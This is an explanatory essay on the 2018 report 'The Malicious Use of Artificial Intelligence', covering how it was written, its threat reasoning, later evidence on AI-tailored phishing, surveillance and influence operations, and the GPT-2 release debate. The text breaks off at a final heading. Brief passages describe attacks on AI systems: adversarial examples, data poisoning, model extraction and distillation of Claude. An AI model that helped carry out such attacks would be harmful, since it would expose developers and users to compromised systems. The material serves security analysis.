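# The 2018 report "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence"

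## How the report was made and how it reasons about threats

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 100-page report published in February 2018, examines how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do deliberate harm. Its 26 authors came from 14 institutions, including the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University; the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge; OpenAI, then a non-profit research company; the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group; and the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. The report tries to identify which attacks progress in AI would make easier or newly possible, and what researchers and policymakers could do about them. It discusses whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run but doesn't reach a conclusion.

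### The workshop and the authors

The work began at a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence" in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired it. According to the Centre, the organisers invited specialists in cybersecurity, AI governance, AI safety, counter-terrorism and law enforcement to discuss automated hacking, targeted propaganda, autonomous weapons and the political problem of who owns and regulates advanced AI.

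The first day opened with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics. Participants then split into groups to discuss possible attacks in one session and possible defences in the next. A smaller group met on the second day to set priorities. They agreed that the subject needed a research agenda and voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and tractable, so that the report could focus on those. The appendix that describes the vote gives no tallies, so a reader cannot tell how much support each measure received.

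The participants met under the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but may reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of the speaker(s)", nor that of anyone else present. Taken strictly, this rules out a list of attendees, yet the appendix names 36 of them with their employers, presumably because they agreed to it. The rule still hides who said what, so the report includes a minority opinion from the workshop without naming who held it.

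Brundage, Avin and others wrote a draft from the workshop notes and further research, then sent it to all the participants and to additional specialists. Of the 26 people who signed the report, 16 are also on the list of 36 workshop participants. The other ten include Hyrum Anderson and Bobby Filar, whose experiments in getting malicious software past detection programs supplied part of the report's evidence. Twenty participants did not sign, including the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson.

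Some journalists confused the report's authors with the workshop's attendees. Vice described "a group of 26 leading AI researchers" meeting in Oxford, and Strategic Finance, a magazine for management accountants, credited the report to "the 26 attending experts". *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018) correctly described the report as the product of a workshop and months of later research. Cussins was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which had paid for part of the work. The confusion makes the report look like the agreed statement of a meeting, which it was not. The authors wrote that many disagreements remained even among themselves.

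*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* dealt with AI that was narrow by later standards. Its markers of progress were image recognition, synthetic faces and games. In a few years, the best image recognition programs had gone from sorting about 70% of pictures correctly to 98%, against a human benchmark of 95%. Synthetic faces had been crude in 2014 and were close to photographic by 2017. Programs could now beat the best human players at games, most notably Go. No program could yet write fluent text on any subject a user chose. AI had also become more accessible. Belfield, one of the co-authors, points out in *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?* that a newcomer could read most papers free, download working code, take online courses and rent computing power by the hour.

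### What counts as malicious use

The report defines malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. A driverless car hitting a pedestrian would count if somebody had tampered with a road sign to cause the crash, but not if the car's software had simply failed. Belfield makes the same distinction, using "AI safety" for preventing accidents and "AI security" for protecting against malice.

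Later publications have kept the concept of malicious use. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adopts it from the 2018 report but widens it somewhat to mean the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, whether or not anyone's security is at stake. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for governments, has a malicious use category that covers harm to "individuals, organisations, or society", which is nearly the 2018 wording.

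The report also considers only technology, chiefly machine learning, that already existed at least as a research demonstration or was plausible within five years, which means up to about 2023. The University of Cambridge press release that accompanied publication, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, gave the period as "the coming decade", so some readers saw a later deadline for these predictions than the report had set.

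They also left a good deal out:

- accidents, and other harm that nobody intends;
- indirect threats to security, such as those that might follow mass unemployment;
- dangers that arise between parties who mean no harm, for instance when rival developers race each other and cut corners on safety;
- the concentration of power in the companies or states that control AI.

Some people at the workshop thought the last of these was the biggest threat of any kind from AI. The report mentions this opinion in an appendix but doesn't discuss it further.

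"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" covers only deliberate harm because nobody had yet surveyed it across every type of attack. Earlier research on the social effects of AI had dealt mostly with unintended harm, such as biased algorithms. The report acknowledges that the threats it excludes are real and urgent, but leaves them to others.

This division seems reasonable, since one report cannot cover everything, but the excluded matters are hard to keep separate from misuse. A year after publication, Allan Dafoe, one of the report's 26 authors, discussed the problem with a colleague in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). The paper argues that people who divide AI risks into misuse and accidents look only at the last step before the harm, where a person misused the system or the system failed. They then look for remedies at that step, such as punishing the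 culprit or restricting the tool. But a technology can also raise the danger by changing everyone's circumstances. Suppose AI made it possible to track another country's missile submarines. A government with purely defensive aims would then have a reason to strike first in a crisis, because its own deterrent might not survive. War could follow even though no one had misused anything and every system had worked as designed.

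Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer this structural view as a complement to the study of misuse, so it does not by itself refute a report that openly leaves structure out. It does show that misuse and structural causes are harder to separate than they seem. For example, a state might break into a rival's computer networks because it fears the rival will do the same. This is malicious use under the 2018 definition, since the intruder means to compromise someone's security. But the rivalry causes the intrusion, and removing one intruder would not reduce the pressure to intrude.

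Avin seems to have drawn the line differently in a Cambridge lecture on 1 March 2018, days after the report came out. In *Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Avin (2018) listed "race dynamics" and "power distribution" under malicious use, as long-term risks. Under that scheme, they are left out of the report because of its five-year limit, not because they are a different kind of problem.

Leaving out the concentration of power weakens the report most where it discusses remedies. The report expects large technology companies to become the safe havens in which most people shelter from AI-enabled attacks, and it acknowledges that this would increase those companies' hold on data and power. Readers need to weigh that increase to decide whether the protection is worth having, but the report rules the subject out of scope. The omission is tolerable in a catalogue of attacks but makes the report a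 rather poor guide to choosing between defences. Later reviews have kept malicious use as a category and covered the missing subject alongside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

### Six properties of AI

The authors knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI when they wrote the report, so they reasoned from the technology. They identified six properties of AI that bear on security and asked how each would help an attacker.

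AI is dual-use, meaning it can be used for harm as well as good. Software that searches programs for flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who break in, and a drone that delivers parcels on its own may differ little from one that delivers explosives. The authors compare AI in this respect to human intelligence, and they doubt that researchers could avoid harmful applications simply by choosing harmless projects.

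AI systems are commonly both efficient and scalable, as "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" defines those terms. A system is efficient if, once trained and deployed, it completes a task more quickly or cheaply than a person could. It is scalable if more computing power, or more copies of the system, would let it complete the task many more times. A face-recognition program is both, because once it is built, using it to watch one more camera costs far less than paying another analyst. The definition of efficiency covers only the finished system, and humans still needed much less time and data than machines to learn a new task. Most of the expense therefore comes at the start, and an attacker who gets hold of a trained system avoids it.

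Chess and Go programs had already exceeded human ability. The authors saw no principled reason why AI performance at other tasks, including harmful ones, should stop at the human level.

Automation can give an attacker anonymity and psychological distance. Someone who sends an autonomous weapon, unlike an assassin with a handgun, does not have to be present or look at the victim.

New developments in AI spread fast. Powerful computers and drones may be expensive, but researchers often reproduced a new algorithm within days or weeks, and many published their source code with their papers. The authors thought it would be difficult to limit this spread.

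The last property is that AI systems have weaknesses different from the programming errors that hackers usually exploit. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning system misclassifies it. Belfield gives the example of a stop sign with changes too slight for a person to notice, which a program classifies as a 45 mph speed limit sign. In data poisoning, an attacker plants training data that causes the system to make mistakes later. An attacker can also exploit mistakes in the goals that designers have given an autonomous system. Nobody had a general solution to any of these problems in 2018.

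### Three changes in the threats

The authors predict from these properties that, unless someone develops adequate defences, existing threats will expand, new threats will appear, and the typical attack will change in character. The table shows which property leads to which prediction.

| Property | Existing threats expand | New threats appear | Typical attack changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient and scalable | More attackers, more attacks, more targets | | More effective, more finely targeted |
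| Exceeds human ability | | Attacks that no person could carry out | More effective |
| Anonymity and distance | More willingness to attack | | Harder to trace |
| Spreads fast | More attackers | | |
| New weaknesses | | Attacks on AI systems themselves | More often aimed at AI systems |

Dual use has no row because it is a premise of the whole argument. If people could use AI only for good, none of the other properties would help an attacker.

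The case for expansion is mostly economic, and a simple inequality captures it, although the authors make the argument in words. An attacker who wants money has reason to go after a target when

*p* × *v* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *v* the gain from a success and *c* the cost of one attempt. Spear phishing, which means fraudulent messages that the sender tailors to one person, has a high *p* but also a high *c*, because somebody skilled has to research the victim. With invented figures: if an attempt costs $50 and works one time in ten, only victims worth more than $500 repay the effort. Cut the cost to 50 cents and anyone worth more than $5 does. People whom no criminal would have bothered with become targets, and criminals who could not afford the method, or did not speak the victim's language, can take it up.

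"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" adds that more people may be willing to attack if they expect to stay anonymous and feel little for the victim. This argument is weaker than the economic one. The evidence is that military drone operators, who strike from far away but still watch their targets, frequently develop post-traumatic stress, which shows that physical distance alone does not spare the attacker distress. It is a guess that full automation would, or that many people hold back from attacks to avoid it, and the report says only that the effect could plausibly be large.

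New threats arise in two ways. Attackers may use AI to do things that no person can do, such as imitating a stranger's voice well enough to fool that person's family. Defenders may also adopt AI and take on its weaknesses. If one system steers a fleet of cars, a single adversarial example could make them all fail together, which no attacker could achieve by deceiving drivers one at a time.

The third change the report predicts is that a larger share of attacks will be both effective and finely targeted. Attackers used to choose between crude attacks on a large scale and precise ones on a small scale, but efficient and scalable systems make that choice less sharp. One hypothetical example is the use of drones with face recognition to kill particular members of a crowd, in place of a bomb that kills whoever is near. This change overlaps with the first, which concerns the number of attacks,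 and the report uses spear phishing to illustrate both.

The whole argument assumes that defences stay the same, so it doesn't establish how much harm the attacks would cause. Cussins left out this assumption when she wrote in her summary that AI-enabled attacks "will outpace traditional cyberattacks". Efficiency and scale help a spam filter as much as they help a spammer, as the authors acknowledge later in the report. Their argument gives good grounds for expecting certain kinds of attack, but much weaker grounds for expecting attackers to overcome defences.

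### Three security domains

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" sorts attacks by what they damage. Threats to digital security compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems, as when an attacker reads secret data, alters it, or keeps the rightful users out. Threats to physical security are physical attacks on people or infrastructure. Threats to political security endanger a society's ability to discuss public matters truthfully, freely and productively, and to legitimately carry out broadly just and beneficial policies.

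These domains overlap, as the authors acknowledge. A hacker who takes over a car's controls attacks a computer and may kill the driver, and an assassination can have a political purpose. Political security is the hardest of the three to define, because its definition includes a judgement about which policies are just and which authority is legitimate. The victim is usually clear in the other two domains, but in political security the attacker may be the government itself, watching its citizens with tools that, in the authors' example, could either catch terrorists or oppress ordinary people. Whether such surveillance counts as malicious use depends on one's view of the government.

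## The attacks it foresaw, and what followed

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* lists 19 kinds of attack across its three domains and tells short stories about four of them. The authors called these scenarios illustrations, "not intended to be definitive forecasts", and gave no probabilities. They said that some might not be technically possible within five years and that others had already begun on a small scale.

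The 19 attacks can't be scored in the usual way because they were not given probabilities. A forecaster who calls a set of events 70% likely has done well if about 70% of them happen. Without such numbers, an attack that never happened is not an error, and some of the 19 were always likely to happen. The broader claims are easier to judge. The authors expected attacks to become more numerous, more effective and more finely targeted unless defences kept pace. One case from each domain gives a fair idea of how far that had happened by February 2023, when their five-year window closed, and by late 2026.

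### Digital security: tailored messages in bulk

The report's central claim about digital attacks is that AI weakens the trade-off between an attack's scale and its effectiveness. The table illustrates this with invented figures for an attacker who has a list of 10,000 people. The smallest payoff worth pursuing is the cost of a message divided by its success rate.

| Message | Cost each | Success rate | Payoff needed | Cost for 10,000 people | Expected successes |
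|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | $0.001 | 1 in 2,000 | over $2 | $10 | 5 |
| Tailored by hand | $30 | 1 in 20 | over $600 | $300,000 | 500 |
| Tailored by AI | $0.05 | 1 in 25 | over $1.25 | $500 | 400 |

The automated message brings in 80% as many victims as the hand-written one for a six-hundredth of the money. This comparison excludes the cost of whatever the attacker must do after a victim responds. If emptying an account takes another $40 of labour, the automated attack needs a payoff above $41.25 to be profitable, compared with $640 for the manual one. That is still a large drop, but its size depends on how much of the whole job a machine can do.

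The report's best evidence was an experiment at ZeroFox, a security company. *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* (Seymour and Tully, 2016) described a program that selected promising Twitter users, found a subject in each person's posts and sent them a short message about it with a link. The test links were harmless and only recorded visits. Of 90 users, between 30% and 66% clicked. The range is wide because software also follows links, as the researchers explained in *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media* (2018). About 30% of the clicks came through Twitter's own web application, which they attributed to real people, and another 36% came from countries where they thought bots unlikely. For comparison, they cited earlier studies, done under other conditions, that found rates of 5–14% for mass phishing and 45% for manual spear phishing.

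Seymour and Tully also ran a two-hour contest between a person and the program. The person sent prepared messages to 129 users and got at most 49 clicks, while the program reached 819 users and got at most 275. The person did slightly better per message, at 38% against 34%, but the program reached more than six times as many people. This is consistent with a weaker trade-off between reach and success rate. But the person sent stock messages to a chosen group without researching each target, and Twitter suited the program because its users were used to short posts in broken English.

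Language models have since removed the need for a forgiving platform. The largest test of AI-tailored phishing on real recipients covered 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its regular security training. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) used AI to gather public information about 3,310 of the employees and write each of them an individual email, and 330 (10.0%) clicked. Generic emails drew clicks from about 4% of recipients, whether a person or a model had written them. A senior researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 other targets did much better, with 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails, although with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%.

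Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring emails with AI almost triples the click rate. This probably overstates the effect, because most people in the generic groups had no public information online, and such people clicked less. Among the roughly 600 recipients of generic emails who did have public information, the published click rates average about 7% for the AI-written email and 5% for the human-written one, so tailoring raised clicks by a factor of perhaps 1.5 to 2. A real attacker might still do better than the researchers did, because the staff had been warned that fake phishing was coming and the researchers used fairly small models on their own hardware.

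A smaller experiment found no gap between automated phishing emails and ones written by human experts. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 people in four groups. Fully automated emails and expert emails each had a click-through rate of 54%, against 12% for a control email. With about 25 people per group, these rates are imprecise, and I would not use them to predict how an ordinary office would behave.

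The 2018 argument depends on the price. The university emails cost under three cents each, so a click cost the attacker about 30 cents. Assuming the researcher's time was worth $30 an hour, each click on a hand-written email would have cost about $14, nearly fifty times as much.

Documented crime was slower to appear than experimental evidence. When "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" was published in 2018, its authors knew of no AI-based attack, but they cited a survey at the hacker conference Black Hat in which 62% of respondents expected one within a year. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that a fraudster had obtained €220,000 from a British energy firm by imitating an executive's voice. The firm's insurer believed the fraudster had used AI, but this was not established. Such cases were still few in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. This is weak evidence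 against the forecast because, as the report had warned, a victim can seldom tell whether a person or a program wrote a message.

By late 2026 there was far more to go on. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company, which makes the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In a separate analysis, Anthropic drew on 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. Several of the cases resemble the 2018 scenarios closely:

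- An espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia automated much of its phishing, and its AI agents rebuilt its malicious software whenever a security product detected it. The 2018 authors had predicted that attackers would use the verdicts of antivirus tools in this way.
- A lone French-speaking activist went after 42 organisations and got inside at least 14.
- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates set agents to search for unknown software flaws around the clock. One workflow produced more than a dozen candidates in a month.

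Anthropic also explains the change much as the 2018 report did, saying that cheaper campaigns make "previously marginal targets viable". Anthropic selected the most notable cases and can observe only the use of its own models, so the cases cannot show how common such attacks are or how much damage AI has added. People still chose the targets, and in several of the most serious intrusions a person directed every step. The cases are still strong evidence that the trade-off has weakened, because small groups and individuals did work that used to need a skilled team.

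Another 2018 scenario was model extraction, in which an attacker sends a remote AI system many inputs and infers its parameters from the outputs. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports Anthropic's accusation that Chinese AI firms tried to extract and replicate Claude's capabilities, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) names Moonshot and DeepSeek among them. The accusation concerns distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Distillation matches the 2018 scenario closely but not exactly, because it copies a model's behaviour without recovering its parameters.

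### Physical security: the cleaning robot

The physical scenario is written as a police report. A cleaning robot enters the car park of a Berlin ministry, joins the ministry's own robots of the same make and spends the day sweeping corridors. When it recognises the finance minister, it drives towards her and explodes. Investigators trace it to a shop where someone bought it with cash, but can trace it no further.

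No attack by an autonomous drone was on record in 2018. The Islamic State and Hamas had used drones, but with human pilots. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" based its forecast on how widely available the components were. Americans had registered more than 670,000 drones, and anyone could download software for detecting faces, planning routes and coordinating swarms. It predicted that the gap between attack and defence would grow in the near term. An email provider can filter messages for all its users at once, but a physical attack can happen anywhere, and radar, nets and lasers are too expensive to install around every crowd. Defenders also can't indefinitely keep spending far more to stop each drone than the attacker spends to launch it.

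In August 2018 drones carrying explosives blew up near President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela at a parade in Caracas. The choice of target recalls the scenario, but there is no sign that AI guided the drones. There seems to be no well-documented attack, before or since February 2023, in which a non-state group used AI to guide a weapon to its victim. The closest example in the 2026 material comes from a summary by the security writer Daniel Miessler, which a reader quoted beneath Schneier's *On Anthropic's AI Misuse Report* (2026). According to Miessler, a small Russian freelance team wrote drone-swarm software meant to choose targets, including people, and to authorise detonation without human approval. He adds that these aims do not show that the software was used successfully in battle.

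The report's forecast of a gap in defenses has held up better than its story of a robot attack. Ordinary public places still have little protection against drones. Yet this gap has not led to the attacks the report warned of, possibly for reasons the report itself gives. An attacker needs explosives as well as a robot. Developed countries control explosives fairly well, and police foil many plots when attackers try to get them. A human pilot may also be good enough for most purposes, which would leave terrorists little reason to use autonomous robots.

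### Political security: propaganda and surveillance

Fabricated video was already spreading when the report was written. In late 2017, Reddit users began posting "deepfakes", at first mostly pornographic films with another person's face swapped in. People had also used automated accounts to try to sway opinion during the Syrian civil war and the 2016 American election, though the report considered it unclear whether this had worked. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" foresaw fake footage of leaders making inflammatory remarks, messages that AI would tailor to individual voters in swing districts, and floods of false or distracting material that would make the truth hard to find. It also expected guilty people to dismiss genuine recordings as forgeries.

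In March 2022, during the war in Ukraine, somebody circulated a fabricated video in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to surrender. The report had foreseen fake videos of leaders, but this one was crude, Zelensky quickly denied it, and it had little visible effect.

The 2026 evidence shows the same difference between output and effect on a larger scale. Anthropic describes nine influence operations and rates their spread on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (a single community on one platform) to six. The table lists five of these operations.

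| Operation | What it produced | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | Batches of 50 tweets posing as public opinion | 1 |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 fake accounts and voter profiles for all 222 constituencies | 2 |
| Bangladeshi fake news | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories | 3 |
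| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily content for a radio station | 4 |

Most of this content drew little or no authentic engagement, and the operations that reached the most people already had a broadcaster. This suggests that the scale argument has a limit, because AI lets an operation produce articles for almost nothing but does not supply readers. A phishing email arrives in the victim's inbox and can succeed if the victim makes one mistake, whereas propaganda has to compete for attention and then change someone's mind. However, Anthropic shut some operations down before they could find an audience, and reach does not measure persuasion. Claude also did not generate images, so these cases provide little evidence about fabricated video.

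The report's political forecast looks strongest on surveillance. In its 2018 story, police arrest a man called Avinash after a prediction system flags his angry posts and his order of materials for a protest. The report argued that many authoritarian governments could already collect data on most citizens but could not afford to analyse it all. Commercial tools were on sale by the end of the report's five-year window. In February 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories documented one such tool, a surveillance product from the firm S2T.

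Anthropic later banned an account that it connects to S2T, which had used Claude to build a platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. In China, a unit that gathers intelligence on religious affairs used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month from a single office, work that had once needed many teams of analysts. An Iranian unit used Claude to go through hundreds of thousands of posts and picked out 39 opposition accounts to monitor. Low engagement limits propaganda but not surveillance, which does not need an audience. The number of people imprisoned because of these systems is unknown.

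### The missing scenario: biological weapons

None of the 19 kinds of attack involves AI helping someone make a biological weapon, which AI developers now treat as one of the most serious forms of misuse. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* discusses biology mainly as a model for handling dangerous research. The omission is understandable, since no program in 2018 could have coached a beginner through laboratory work. One scenario does describe AI giving unskilled people abilities that used to require expertise, using the example of a self-aiming rifle.

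It is uncertain whether the omission has mattered yet. Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Models have improved a good deal since mid-2025, however. Anthropic's biological cases do not settle the question either, because the company's report, according to the highlights Schneier quotes, generally does not establish that anyone completed a biological weapon.

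### Attackers and defenders

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" also predicted that, once attackers and defenders both had AI, defences would reach well-organised institutions first. Technology companies can adopt a new protection as soon as it works and is worth the price, and governments and large corporations, which have the most to lose, would follow. The report therefore predicted that the most catastrophic attacks, such as one on a weapons facility, would be the least likely. Poorer states, small businesses, companies slow to adopt technology and private individuals would remain exposed unless someone built protection into the products they already used. Incentives make this worse, because people whose data a company loses in a breach usually could not have improved that company's security.

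The 2026 cases support the report's worry about exposed groups more than its optimism about strong ones. The espionage group linked to Russia took email records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. Criminals also reached weaker victims through their suppliers. Anthropic describes one case in which associates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a single software provider and extracted the data of roughly 200 of its customers. The report had favoured large central providers because one good filter can protect everybody, but it also warned that a breach at the centre would do more damage.

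"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" said people would be much harder to secure than machines, and noted that even cybersecurity experts fall for tailored messages. One reason to agree is that engineers can fix a flaw once and send the fix to every copy of a program, but each person has to learn caution separately, and many jobs involve opening messages from strangers. At the German university, the commercial filter flagged one of 3,949 phishing emails when the researchers tested it, and a tenth of the staff who received AI-tailored emails clicked despite the warning.

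Czybik and colleagues therefore advise organisations to assume that somebody will click and to limit the damage with technical measures, such as requiring a second proof of identity and restricting what each account can reach. Security then depends less on people's vigilance. A university has a security office to set up these measures, but private individuals mostly depend on whatever their bank or email provider has built in.

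## Whether to publish AI research, and the test of GPT-2

Keeping the most dangerous tools away from attackers can protect people from AI-enabled attacks, as can better defences. In 2018, restricting access to those tools meant questioning the practice of publishing AI research openly.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brundage, Avin and their co-authors, starts from the observation that AI is dual-use and spreads quickly. A researcher who publishes everything by default therefore equips attackers along with everyone else, so it might sometimes be right to delay or withhold a result.

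"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" raised that last step as a question for discussion and proposed no rule. It stressed that openness lets researchers build on each other's work and helps theoretical advances quickly find practical uses. It also warned against citing misuse as an excuse when the real motive is to stay ahead of competitors, and asked anyone who withholds work to explain why in public.

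The argument for withholding research is incomplete because publishing also helps defenders. Whether to withhold a result depends on whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it, and the 2018 report gives no method for working that out.

### The options and their weaknesses

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" suggested four approaches for further study. One was pre-publication risk assessment, in which researchers consider what harm a capability could do if anyone could use it, then decide how much to publish. Computer security researchers already do something similar when they publish proof that a flaw exists but not a working attack. One candidate for assessment in 2018 was software from the company Lyrebird that would imitate a chosen person's voice, which could help both fraudsters and honest testers probing a company's defences. The report left open whether such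 assessments were premature.

A figure in the report shows why partial publication might help. One axis is openness, which runs from a vague description of an achievement, through an outline of the program, to source code, trained models and tutorials. As openness increases, reproducing the result takes less skill. The figure contains no measurements and leaves out money, although according to the accompanying text, sharing less also raises the computing power needed to reproduce the result.

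Under central access licensing, people use a capability on the provider's computers but never receive the code. The provider can forbid malicious use in its terms and limit how fast anyone uses the service, which could make bulk phishing unprofitable. A third option is to share hazardous results only among organisations that meet agreed security standards and perhaps accept random inspections. The group would publish the results if it found no danger in wider circulation.

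Finally, "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" drew on other dual-use fields, such as biology, chemistry and nuclear technology, and presented cryptography as a warning. Governments had tried to control exports of encryption through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms and dual-use goods, and had run into serious difficulties. Like encryption, AI algorithms are immaterial, run on ordinary computers, have many legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. The report described similar controls as governments' likely default for AI, and argued that governments should avoid them or at least adopt them very cautiously.

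"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" also acknowledged other weaknesses. Attackers could still extract a model offered through central access, and well-funded ones can steal code. Central access also concentrates power in the provider, whose own staff might misuse the system or hide a back door in it. The report concluded that restricting code could not stop every attacker, but that combined with other measures it could reduce the risk from less capable ones.

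Even that depends on keeping the model secret. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the trained model. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the model leaked 12 days later.

### A call for secrecy?

Some of the press treated the report's questions as demands. Futurism's *Making AI More Secret Could Prevent Us From Making It Better* said that the report called for AI to be "kept in the hands of a select few" and recommended withholding research. The discussion site Slashdot linked to MIT Technology Review's coverage under the headline *AI Experts Say Some Advances Should Be Kept Secret*. Simonite's Wired article, *Why Artificial Intelligence Researchers Should Be More Paranoid* (2018), instead stressed the moral burden on researchers, and BigDATAwire's *‘Dual-Use’ AI Poses New Security Threats* (2018)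 described a call to consider and reduce possible misuse before releasing code.

Futurism objected that technology companies already hide their algorithms, that outsiders need to see code to find bias in it, and that shared scrutiny makes systems harder to attack. These are good reasons to open up products that companies already use on the public, but weaker objections to delaying the release of a new attack tool, which was the 2018 report's concern. Futurism also reported a more damaging complaint from the analyst Jon Collins, that the report said little about how likely its scenarios were. Without some estimate of how likely they are, nobody can weigh the risk of publishing against the benefits.

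One Slashdot commenter asked what general condition makes the spread of nuclear engineering bad for almost everybody when the spread of news about a software bug is not. The 2018 report had left this question open, and it soon became a practical one.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. It could continue a given opening for a page or more, but sometimes wrote nonsense, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, the training code and the data. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists misleading news, impersonation, abusive or fake posts, and spam and phishing as the uses that worried OpenAI. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was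 not sure the decision was right.

The people who ran this experiment had helped write the 2018 report. Brundage, its lead author, had moved to OpenAI and wrote the GPT-2 announcement with others, including Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had also co-written the report. Two of the report's other authors, Allan Dafoe and Rebecca Crootof, commented on drafts of the announcement.

In May, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release: it would publish successively larger versions of GPT-2 and study the effects of each. The sizes below are in parameters, the numbers in a model that are adjusted during training.

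| Date in 2019 | Size of model released | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Published the paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Published sample outputs for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | Published a model contract for sharing between organisations |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

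OpenAI also gave the full model to four research partners before its public release, so the experiment combined risk assessment with sharing among trusted parties.

Many researchers were hostile. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), critics accused OpenAI of staging a media stunt and needlessly holding back an important advance. The machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard took the decision more seriously, but did not come down for or against it. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), Howard estimated that training a copy would take 80 graphics processors for a month and cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error, so secrecy would give society a couple of months to prepare. But Howard most feared an attack by a foreign government, which could easily pay, while small organisations that might help with defence could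 not.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had co-published the 2018 report, also criticized OpenAI for showing the full model to journalists but not to academics, and for publishing a list of dangers without rigorously assessing them. EFF particularly disliked OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure", which in computer security means telling a software maker about a flaw and keeping it quiet until the maker has fixed it. No company could fix society's vulnerability to fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for full release.

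EFF was right about the assessment and the missing date. OpenAI's later updates partly answered both complaints by explaining its criteria and reporting its partners' findings. EFF also feared that other laboratories would follow OpenAI's example and use safety to justify publishing less, much as "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" had warned. The GPT-2 episode can't show whether that fear was justified, because OpenAI eventually published the model.

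Copying GPT-2 took only a little longer than the "days or weeks" that the 2018 report had given for new algorithms. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced a plan to publish a copy in defiance of OpenAI. Yet in August OpenAI knew of no public release of a full-size model, so for six months the groups able to publish one had held back. By November others had released larger models, so the last stage of the delay can't have protected anyone much. OpenAI said it was completing its plan partly to give the field a full test case.

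### Grover and the case for release

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger. Their paper, *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, introduced Grover, a model that writes a news article to match a given headline, date and publication. Its largest version was as big as GPT-2 and cost about $25,000 to train. People rated real propaganda articles 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and Grover's rewrites of them 2.42.

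The researchers then trained Grover to tell its own articles from human ones. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best alternative detectors. They concluded that keeping generators private would leave defenders with little recourse, and that releasing them was critical.

Part of Grover's advantage came from size. The detector that scored 92% had 1.5 billion parameters, while the others had at most 355 million. At 355 million, Grover recognised the largest model's articles 79.5% of the time, against 70.1% for a detector built from GPT-2. The detectors also trained on 5,000 examples of the attacker's output, which a defender may not have. And a detector with 92% accuracy works poorly where fakes are rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 articles come from a machine and the detector is right 92% of the time about both kinds. It catches 92 fakes and wrongly flags 792 human articles,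 so about nine in ten of its alarms are false. OpenAI thought a working detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

The two teams behaved more alike than their arguments suggest. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) reports that the Grover team at first gave its larger models only to researchers who emailed to ask, then made them public several months later.

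### What OpenAI found about misuse

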